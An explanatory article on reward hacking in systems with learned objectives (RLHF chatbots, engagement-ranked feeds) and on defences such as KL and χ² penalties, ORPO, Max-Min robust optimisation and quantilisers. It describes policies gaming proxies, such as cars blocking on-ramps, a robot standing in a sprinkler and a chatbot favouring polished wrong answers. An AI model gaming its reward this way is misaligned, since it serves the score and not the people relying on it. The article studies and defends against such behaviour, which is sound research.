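# Robust optimisation and feedback-loop safeguards for systems with learned objectives

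## Learned objectives and how optimisation exposes their errors

Robust optimisation and feedback-loop safeguards are two families of methods for AI systems whose objective is learned from data. Engineers cannot write a formula for a helpful answer or a post worth reading, but they can ask people which of two answers is better, or record what website visitors click, and fit a model to this data to score new answers or posts. A second system then learns to produce or pick whatever scores highly. The score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true objective*, what the designers or users want, which the system never observes directly.

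Scores of this kind contain errors, and optimisation makes those errors more common. It moves a system towards the outputs with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. The errors would matter little if they stayed as rare as they were in the original data.

### A chatbot and a feed

Developers of a chatbot usually start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. But written answers are expensive, and for tone or tact there is no single right answer to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons, fit a *reward model* to them and train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

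*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates preference data with an entry from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is wise to check a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. The record does not include the reason, which could have been the accuracy, the length or the caveat. A reward model fitted to many such records may reward any of them.

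The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting means finding the scoring function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. In practice, developers build r by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number.

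A social media feed gets its objective from behaviour instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains the engagement formula that Twitter published in 2023. Models predict the probability of each kind of interaction between a user and a tweet, and the system ranks tweets by the weighted sum of these probabilities. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites a weight on replies up to 27 times that on likes. With weights of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.37, while one with chances of 4% and 3% scores 0.85. The second post ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and the reply may well be angry. X, as Twitter is now called, released new code in January 2026.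 According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a transformer based on xAI's Grok model has replaced the hand-built features, but the system still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

The feed can go wrong in two ways: the prediction of engagement may be off, and engagement may be a poor sign of what people want. Surveys give a rough measure of the second error. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Epstein and colleagues, with 715 American users in autumn 2024, found that the posts available from followed accounts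 tended to match people's stated values (an average rank correlation of 0.302), while the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.150). Survey answers are also a proxy for what people want, but a ranking that served their considered wishes should not do worse than a plain list of posts from accounts they chose.

### Training against the score

Once the chatbot's developers have a reward model, they train the policy against it, with a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

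maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of responses drawn from π. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over these responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π often gives responses that the reference would almost never give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

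For each prompt this problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_opt, though real training only approximates this optimum. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. If one response scores three points higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 400 at β = 0.5. A large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring response.

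Solving the formula for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to fit a policy directly to comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

### Why accuracy on average is not enough

The proxy reward is r = u + e, where u is the true value of a response and e is the reward model's error. In an invented example, a prompt has four possible responses.

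| Response | Reference probability | True value u | Error e | Proxy reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 10% | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct but rambling | 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evasive | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, polished and wrong | 1% | 0 | +5 | 5 |

This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards. Under the reference policy, its errors cancel exactly and their average size is a tenth of a point. In a test on random pairs of responses, only about one pair in fifty would include the polished wrong answer, and the model ranks the other three responses correctly. We now apply the formula for π_opt with smaller and smaller β.

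| β | Probability of the polished wrong answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 18% | 3.02 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 4.34 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.96 | 0.10 |

At first the policy's true quality improves, because it replaces evasive answers with correct ones. Then the one badly over-scored response comes to dominate its output. The proxy reward rises in every row of the table, so a developer who watches only that column sees nothing wrong. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, and *reward hacking* is gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. Liu and colleagues make the general statistical point that error should be judged at the responses that optimisation selects, rather than averaged over the observed comparisons.

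Some errors in a learned objective are harmless. The simplest case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) is a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere. Optimising it does no damage because it still ranks responses correctly. A large error is also harmless if no optimiser ever reaches the response it affects, while a small change of policy can be enough to reach a flaw close to the starting point. Wahi therefore does not treat distance from the reference policy as a measure of danger in itself.

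The general idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Later writers reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is now known as Goodhart's law.

### The gold-model experiment

The adage does not specify how much optimisation is too much. Measuring that with human judges takes a great many labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, used as a stand-in for the true objective. This *gold reward model* labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion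 parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

They optimised using reinforcement learning, mostly with β set to zero, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n involves no training, but it can still expose a scorer's flaws. In the invented example above, the polished wrong answer is selected whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens 15% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 100.

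Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that Wahi, following later work, gives as an upper bound. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score rose and then fell, and for best-of-n it followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each proxy. The slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak lies at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). Beyond d = a/b the optimised responses are worse than those of the untouched starting policy. If a were 1 and b were 0.25 (numbers chosen only for ease), the peak would come at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, or roughly 150 samples per prompt.

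The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment to n = 60,000, and it successfully predicted the later results. Reinforcement learning followed a different form, d(a − b log d), with its own constants. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

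Random noise in the proxy would not by itself make the curve turn down. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Among outputs with proxy reward s, the expected true value is ρ²s, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. With ρ = 0.7, about half of the apparent gain is real, but more proxy reward still means higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to failures outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation lengthens the policy's answers past the point where longer is better.

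The experiment used GPT-3-era models, and the gold model was itself a learned stand-in, so the results leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The pattern has also appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. It finds that the reinforcement-learning form fits well there too, though a quadratic in d fits about equally well. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small workshop experiment on legal questions, found that surface features of good legal writing increased under training while accuracy fell on 84 held-out items. But the rise and fall is not universal. Wahi cites theoretical work on selection at inference time in which, depending on the proxy, true reward may improve throughout, decline from the first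 step, or fall and then recover.

### Static error and feedback loops

In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the proxy is fixed, so its error e(x, y) is the same function throughout training. Training changes only how often the policy produces outputs where the error is large. This is *static misspecification*, where the objective is wrong in a way that doesn't change.

In a *feedback loop*, the system's outputs change the data, ratings or inputs that later shape the system. Engineers deploy policy π₁, people react to it, and those reactions produce a new proxy r₂, which engineers optimise to get the next policy π₂. The error in the second round therefore depends on π₁. Epstein and colleagues describe how this might happen on X. A user replies to a post to object to it, and the ranker treats the reply as strong evidence of interest and shows more posts like it, which draw more objections.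 Their data partly fit this account. Among Democrats, the values in posts that people replied to ran slightly against their own (a correlation of −0.07), but among Republicans the correlation was slightly positive. They note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

Feedback loops also make the effect of ranking harder to measure. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with a chronological one at a single moment, and they note that this baseline is not independent of the algorithm. Over months, the ranked feed influences whom people follow and what authors write, and both affect the chronological feed. Auditors who treat that feed as untouched by the algorithm could miss much of the effect.

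Feedback loops can also help. Developers often collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model so that it covers the responses the policy now gives. Assuming for simplicity that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69·b·d and the eleventh only about 0.10·b·d. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

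Wahi distinguishes optimisation processes by whether the evaluator changes. Many rounds of training against an unchanged evaluator still count as adaptation to a fixed target, whereas repairing the evaluator after each exploit changes the problem the next round of optimisation solves. A defence built for one of these processes may do nothing for the other.

Robust optimisation is meant for static error. Its methods accept a lower proxy reward to rely less on scores that may be wrong. One method is to keep the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model has seen data. Another is *pessimism*, which lowers a response's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. A third is to choose the policy with the best worst-case result across an *uncertainty set*, the objectives that the designer considers possible.

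A deployed system influences its own future training data, ratings and inputs, and feedback-loop safeguards are meant to keep that influence from enlarging the system's errors. Engineers can limit how strongly each new model responds to data that its predecessor helped create, or set aside some data that the system did not influence.

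## Optimising for the worst objective in a plausible set

Robust optimisation goes back to the decision theory of the 1950s, and in particular to a rule of the statistician Abraham Wald. The rule, *maximin*, is to find the worst result that each option could have and choose the option whose worst result is best. For a policy π and an unknown reward R, this means solving

maximise over π: min over R in U of E_π[R]

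E_π[R] is the policy's average reward under R, and U is the uncertainty set. The inner minimum can be pictured as the move of an *adversary*, an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and then picks the reward in U that gives it the lowest average. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has the same form, with a set of probability distributions in place of the set of rewards.

Suppose the developers of the chatbot in the four-response example think two reward functions are possible. The first is the current reward model, which assigns 5 to the polished wrong answer and 3.5 to the concise correct one. The second differs only in assigning 0 to the polished answer. Maximin selects the concise answer, whose worst value is 3.5. If the developers gave the first function a probability of 90% and maximised the expected reward, they would choose the polished answer instead (4.5 against 3.5). Maximin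 doesn't use such probabilities, which is useful when nobody can supply them, but it means a single far-fetched function in U can determine the choice.

To be useful, the set U has to allow larger errors for some responses than for others, ideally where the reward model has seen little data. If U contains every reward function within δ of the reward model's score at every response, the worst case is that score minus δ everywhere, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one whatever the value of δ.

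### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers the objectives a designer may have had from the stated reward and the training environment. Designers make sure that a reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those scenarios and weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. The method uses the inferred objectives to plan cautiously in new environments.

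Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on maps of paths and grass, with a reward that subtracts one point per step and ten per patch of grass. The robot then encounters sand, for which the reward as written subtracts nothing extra. But the robot would have behaved the same on the training maps whatever sand was worth, so the designer's choice of reward is no evidence of sand's true value. If that value could be −10, 0 or +10, a five-step route across one patch of sand scores −15 at worst, while an eight-step detour around it scores −8, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

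*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on this method, describes the first stage as Bayesian inference that gives each candidate reward function a probability. The planner samples candidates and can then take the worst case state by state or over a whole trajectory. The state-by-state version is more pessimistic because a different candidate can be the worst in each state, so the total can be lower than any single candidate would give the trajectory. The planner can also compare each state with a fixed baseline. The candidates need some common zero point because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under it, but can change which candidate looks worst.

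Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the approach can reduce side effects and reward hacking. But it requires candidate objectives and some account of how designers choose rewards, both of which a later approach replaces with a single number.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a proxy by its correlation with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The task has many steps, and at each step an agent in state s takes action a and moves to a new state. A policy's *occupancy measure* μ_π(s, a) is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the average reward over this distribution. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the state is the prompt and the action is the response.

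Under their definition, a proxy has correlation ρ > 0 with the true reward over state–action pairs drawn from the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because the reference policy sets the threshold, a mediocre policy does not count as reward hacking if it earns more true reward than the reference.

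Earlier definitions were stricter. One accepted a proxy as unhackable only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling, and work on robust decision processes limited how far the two could differ in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in realistic cases the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states. Their definition allows this in states the reference policy rarely or never visits.

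One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is negative total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

High correlation alone does not prevent a policy from doing worse than the reference policy. In the four-response example, ρ was 0.92, but the policy with β = 0.25 did far worse.

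### Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation

From here on, r is the proxy reward and u the true reward, each standardised to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. E_π[u] is therefore the new policy's true improvement over the reference policy. Let w be the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, which is how many times as often the new policy takes a given action as the reference policy does. The *χ² divergence* is the variance of w under the reference policy, and it is zero when the two policies behave identically. Because it squares the ratio, a few actions that become far more common can dominate it.

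Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

E_π[u] ≥ (1/ρ) · (E_π[r] − √(1−ρ²) · √χ²)

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), trains the policy to maximise the expression in brackets. It is unrelated to odds-ratio preference optimisation, which has the same initials.

The penalty in RLHF compares the actions that two policies would take in the same state. ORPO also compares the states they reach, which can matter a great deal in long tasks. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes similar actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true improvement. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the two comparisons are equivalent, and the only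 remaining choice is whether to measure distance with KL or χ².

The researchers tested ORPO in five environments. Training on the proxy without any penalty led to reward hacking in all of them. In the diabetes simulator, the true return was −72,600 for the reference policy, −599,000 after training without a penalty, and −47,600 with ORPO. In a pandemic simulator, the corresponding figures were −12.3, −29.6 and −11.2. These are medians over five runs. The researchers chose the best of several penalty coefficients by comparing true returns, which a developer could not do.

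### From adversary to penalty

ORPO keeps a fixed proxy and penalises departure from the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead applies Wald's rule. The uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, and the Max-Min method trains a policy against the worst of them. Although the set is enormous, the problem of finding the worst reward function for a given policy has an exact solution that can be derived in a few lines.

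Any reward in the set, in standard units, has the form

u = ρ·r + √(1−ρ²)·n

where n has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and no correlation with r. The adversary controls only n. Averaging over what the new policy does is the same as averaging over the reference policy with weights w, so the true improvement is

E_π[u] = ρ·E_π[r] + √(1−ρ²)·E_ref[w·n]

To make the last term as negative as possible, the adversary should make n low wherever w is high. But n must stay uncorrelated with r, so the adversary can use only the part of w that r does not explain. The total variance of w is χ². Its covariance with r is E_π[r], so r explains E_π[r]² of that variance and leaves χ² − E_π[r]². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible value of E_ref[w·n] is minus the square root of what is left. Hence

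E_π[u] ≥ ρ·E_π[r] − √(1−ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[r]²)

A single penalty replaces the minimum over infinitely many rewards, so the developer never has to construct the worst reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The correlation constraint applies across all states jointly, so the adversary cannot make every state bad at once, as it could if the worst case were chosen separately for each state.

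Suppose a policy has E_π[r] = 1 and χ² = 2, so the second square root is 1. At ρ = 0.9 the guarantee is 0.9 − 0.44 = +0.46, so the policy must be better than the reference by at least 0.46 standard deviations of true reward. At ρ = 0.4 it is 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so the policy could be up to 0.52 standard deviations worse than the reference. The guarantee changes sign at ρ = 0.71. ORPO's bound for the same policy is looser, at +0.43 and −0.74, but it changes sign at the same point because both bounds are positive exactly when E_π[r] exceeds √(1−ρ²)·√χ².

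The formula also works on the four-response example, where ρ = 0.92 and the policies come from the usual KL-penalised training.

| β | Proxy gain E_π[r] | χ² | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 39 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 2.94 | 94 | −0.93 | −0.83 |

The guarantee peaks at β = 1 and then falls, as the true value does. A developer who knew ρ could have stopped in time without seeing the true values. The bound is so close to the true value here because the reward model's main error is on the polished wrong answer, which is also where the adversary would put the error.

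Some changes of policy incur no penalty. If a chatbot's developers multiply each response's reference probability by 1 + c·r, for a small constant c, then r explains all of the variation in w. This leaves the adversary no unexplained variation to exploit, so the guarantee is ρ·c. In the example, the largest possible c is 1.07, which removes the evasive answer and guarantees an improvement of 0.98, more than any row of the table. The exponential reweighting in KL-penalised training multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring responses by much more, and their scores most need checking.

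### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng used the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues. In Traffic, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commute time. In Pandemic, an agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, and the proxy leaves out political cost. In Glucose, an agent doses insulin, and the proxy measures the patient's expected costs instead of health. In Tomato, a robot waters plants on a grid and earns a proxy bonus for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants seem watered. The RLHF environment uses a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. In their version, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger model, because a policy optimised enough against it could hack it too.

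In the table, true returns are in each environment's own units. Worst-case returns are in standard units and are computed with the value of ρ used to train Max-Min.

| Environment | ρ | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
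| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

ORPO has the higher true return in three environments and Max-Min in two. Max-Min beats the reference policy in all five, but ORPO falls below it in Pandemic, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In their Pandemic runs, ORPO had outperformed the reference policy.

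Max-Min has the better worst-case return everywhere, but the comparison favours it because it trains on that quantity. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. At ρ = 0.7, a worst case of −5.3 million corresponds to a χ² of about 5 × 10¹³. A few enormous estimates of w can produce values this extreme, and the worst case is not a forecast of the harm measured by a real reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng's worst-case results omit the reference policy, but its score follows from the formula. With E_π[r] = 0 and χ² = 0, it scores zero. All five Max-Min policies score below zero. An exact solution to the max-min problem could not, because the reference policy is always an option, and for a one-reply chatbot the exact solution would score above zero. So either training did not solve the max-min problem, or the estimates of w were poor, or both. The trained policies did improve true return, but the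 bound does not guarantee that improvement.

Estimating w is the weak point of both methods. It can't be calculated directly in large environments, so the researchers train a classifier to tell the new policy's state–action pairs from the reference policy's, and use its log-odds to estimate log w. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that in the original ORPO code for Traffic, the classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4, which is what guessing would give. With much longer training, they brought it below 0.2. When they reran ORPO with a better classifier in four environments, its worst-case return improved in all of them. Its true return rose in Pandemic and Glucose, but fell from −666 to −799 in Traffic and from 9.10 to 7.96 in Tomato. Some of ORPO's lead on true return may therefore come from a penalty that its training enforced only loosely. Better estimates also need much more data. The sampling error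 in Liu, Sun and Zheng's bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

Averaging over many possible rewards is a fairer test of robustness than using only the worst cases, which Max-Min is trained to handle. For Traffic and Pandemic, Liu, Sun and Zheng drew 1,000 reward functions from the set at each of several values of ρ and scored every policy on all of them. Max-Min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of ρ. However, the rewards still came from the kind of set that the method assumes.

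### Adding known features

The general set includes reward functions that no designer would want. Linear Max-Min shrinks the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In Traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and headway (the distance between vehicles), and the adversary chooses only their weights. These weights are easy to inspect. For nearly every policy, the worst case put the most weight on headway, so that is the part of the reward the designer most needs to check.

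The results are much better when the assumption holds. With the adversary limited to the proxy's own features, Linear Max-Min had worst-case returns of +0.20 in Traffic and +0.65 in Pandemic, both above the reference policy's zero. Max-Min scored −0.06 and −1.11. Linear Max-Min also had the best true return of any method in Pandemic (−9.9) and nearly matched ORPO in Traffic (−675).

Liu, Sun and Zheng then gave the adversary the features of the true reward, which include commute time in Traffic and political cost in Pandemic. Linear Max-Min had not been trained on these features, and its worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while Max-Min's hardly changed. Linear Max-Min then did worse than Max-Min in Traffic but still much better in Pandemic.

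The variant also has a narrow range of use. Liu, Sun and Zheng left it out of Glucose and RLHF, where each reward has only one feature, and out of Tomato, whose reward does not break down neatly into features. They note that in Glucose, choosing a sensible combination of health measures would require medical knowledge.

### Choosing the correlation

Whether the general set contains the true reward depends only on ρ. Any true reward that varies under the reference policy has some correlation with the proxy, and its average and spread do not affect which policy is best. If the developer's ρ is too low, the guarantee still holds as long as the policy's proxy return is above the reference policy's, but if ρ is too high, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

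One way to estimate ρ is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculate the correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval around the result. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.79. This range includes 0.71, where the guarantee for the policy with E_π[r] = 1 and χ² = 2 changes sign, so 100 labels would not be enough to tell whether that policy is an improvement.

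In their experiments, they instead trained policies at several values of ρ and chose the one with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward. But each policy was scored against the adversary at the ρ used to train it, and a higher ρ constrains the adversary more, so the scores are not directly comparable. The rule can also miss better policies. In Glucose, it selected ρ = 0.9, which gave a true return of −48,200, although ρ = 0.8 gave −33,300.

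Max-Min's performance depends heavily on the choice of ρ. Liu, Sun and Zheng report its true returns at nine values of ρ in each of the four environments other than RLHF. Max-Min beat the reference policy in only 13 of these 36 settings. In Traffic, it did so only at ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4.

Failed training seems a likelier cause of the poor results at low ρ than excessive caution, which is the paper's explanation but does not fit the mathematics well. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1−ρ²)/ρ, which is about 0.5 at ρ = 0.9 and 10 at ρ = 0.1. A policy trained with a weight of 10 should stay close to the reference policy and earn about the same true reward. In Tomato, however, the policy trained at ρ = 0.1 earned 0.13, while the reference policy earned 5.96.

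### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Both bounds require *coverage*, which means the new policy must not do anything that the reference policy never does. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward for behaviour the reference policy never produces, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low. A language model technically meets the condition because it gives almost every response some tiny probability. But if the reference policy produces a response with a probability of one in a million and the new policy nearly always produces it, χ² is close to a million, and the guarantee is useless unless ρ is almost exactly 1.

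Some of the trained policies left the covered region. In Traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in state–action pairs that the classifier labelled as never visited by the reference policy, and Max-Min spent none. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded such trajectories from the worst-case scores and reported the time spent outside the region separately. ORPO's score of −19,600 in Traffic is therefore too favourable, because its worst case would have no lower limit if the excluded trajectories were counted.

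In Tomato, the exclusion changes the ranking. ORPO with the better classifier has a worst case of −1.09 on covered behaviour, better than Max-Min's −1.37, but it spends three times as long in unseen pairs (0.003% against 0.001%). Max-Min would have the better overall worst case only if the reward in those pairs could be lower than about −13,500 standard deviations, which is hard to imagine when the true reward counts watered tomatoes.

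The classifier found no uncovered behaviour in Pandemic or Glucose under any method, but Liu, Sun and Zheng warn that it may have failed to detect rare events. Such a failure would be serious, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the proxy is likely to do so in states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

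## Limits on departure from a trusted policy

Max-Min needs an estimate of ρ. A cruder defence limits how far the policy can move from a trusted one, without modelling the proxy's errors. The choice of distance measure strongly affects which of those errors can still affect the policy.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser* in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

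Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 leads to one at most once in 10,000.

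No other method that gives this guarantee for every possible cost achieves a higher expected utility. The whole cost might fall on a single action, so any such method must cap each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, expected utility is highest when the method gives each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a quantiliser does.

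In the four-response example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives the concise correct answer 90% of the time and the polished wrong one 10% of the time, for a mean true value of 3.6. A KL-penalised policy at the same KL divergence (2.3 nats) gives the polished wrong answer half the time, and its mean true value is 1.7. But with q = 0.01, the quantiliser always gives the polished wrong answer.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since no response can become more than n times as likely. The polished wrong answer reached 15% with 16 draws, just under its cap of 16%.

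These limits are useful only if the base distribution is safe. If it leads to a disaster 1% of the time, the bound at q = 0.01 is 100%, which guarantees nothing. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption of safety by arguing that people may leave some failures out of a reward function, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make. It adds that nothing can assure good performance without such an assumption.

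MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, because the factors of 1/q multiply. A language model that quantilised each token with q = 0.5 could make a particular 20-token answer about a million times as likely. Quantilising whole sequences avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for doing so in Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice.

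Quantilisers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The base distribution's expected harm is then large, even if equally large benefits offset it, and a quantiliser can multiply that harm without keeping the benefits.

### KL against χ²

RLHF developers usually limit departure from a reference policy with a KL penalty. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RLHF training algorithm, also restricts the size of each update, but as Liu and colleagues explain, it does so relative to the previous policy. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so keeping the policy near the reference depends on the KL penalty.

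KL divergence is the average of log w over the new policy's responses, where w is again the ratio of new to reference probability. χ² is the average of w over the same responses, minus one. Because of the logarithm, KL divergence rises far less than χ² when a rare response becomes much more likely. The table compares an ordinary improvement with an exploit. In the improvement, a response three points better than the one it replaces goes from 10% to 20%. In the exploit, a response with a reference probability of one in a million and a score inflated by 1,000 goes to 1%.

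| Change | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response, 10% to 20% | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Over-scored response, one in a million to 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 100 |

The exploit's KL divergence from the trusted policy is only about twice that of the ordinary improvement, but its χ² divergence is 900 times as large. With a penalty coefficient of 1, both changes still increase the reward net of a KL penalty, but only the ordinary improvement increases the reward net of a χ² penalty. A KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 120 to remove the net gain from this exploit, and that would also remove the net gain from the ordinary improvement. KL divergence is never larger than χ² divergence, so limiting χ² also limits KL, but a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a huge χ² divergence.

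### Catastrophic Goodhart

If a proxy's errors can be large enough, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with only a small KL divergence from the trusted policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with a *heavy tail*, where the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

The proxy reward is again the true value plus an error, r = u + e. Kwa and colleagues assume that, under the reference policy, r has a heavy upper tail because of the errors, while u has a light one. They also assume that the reward depends only on the finished response, as it does in RLHF, so any reweighting of responses corresponds to some policy.

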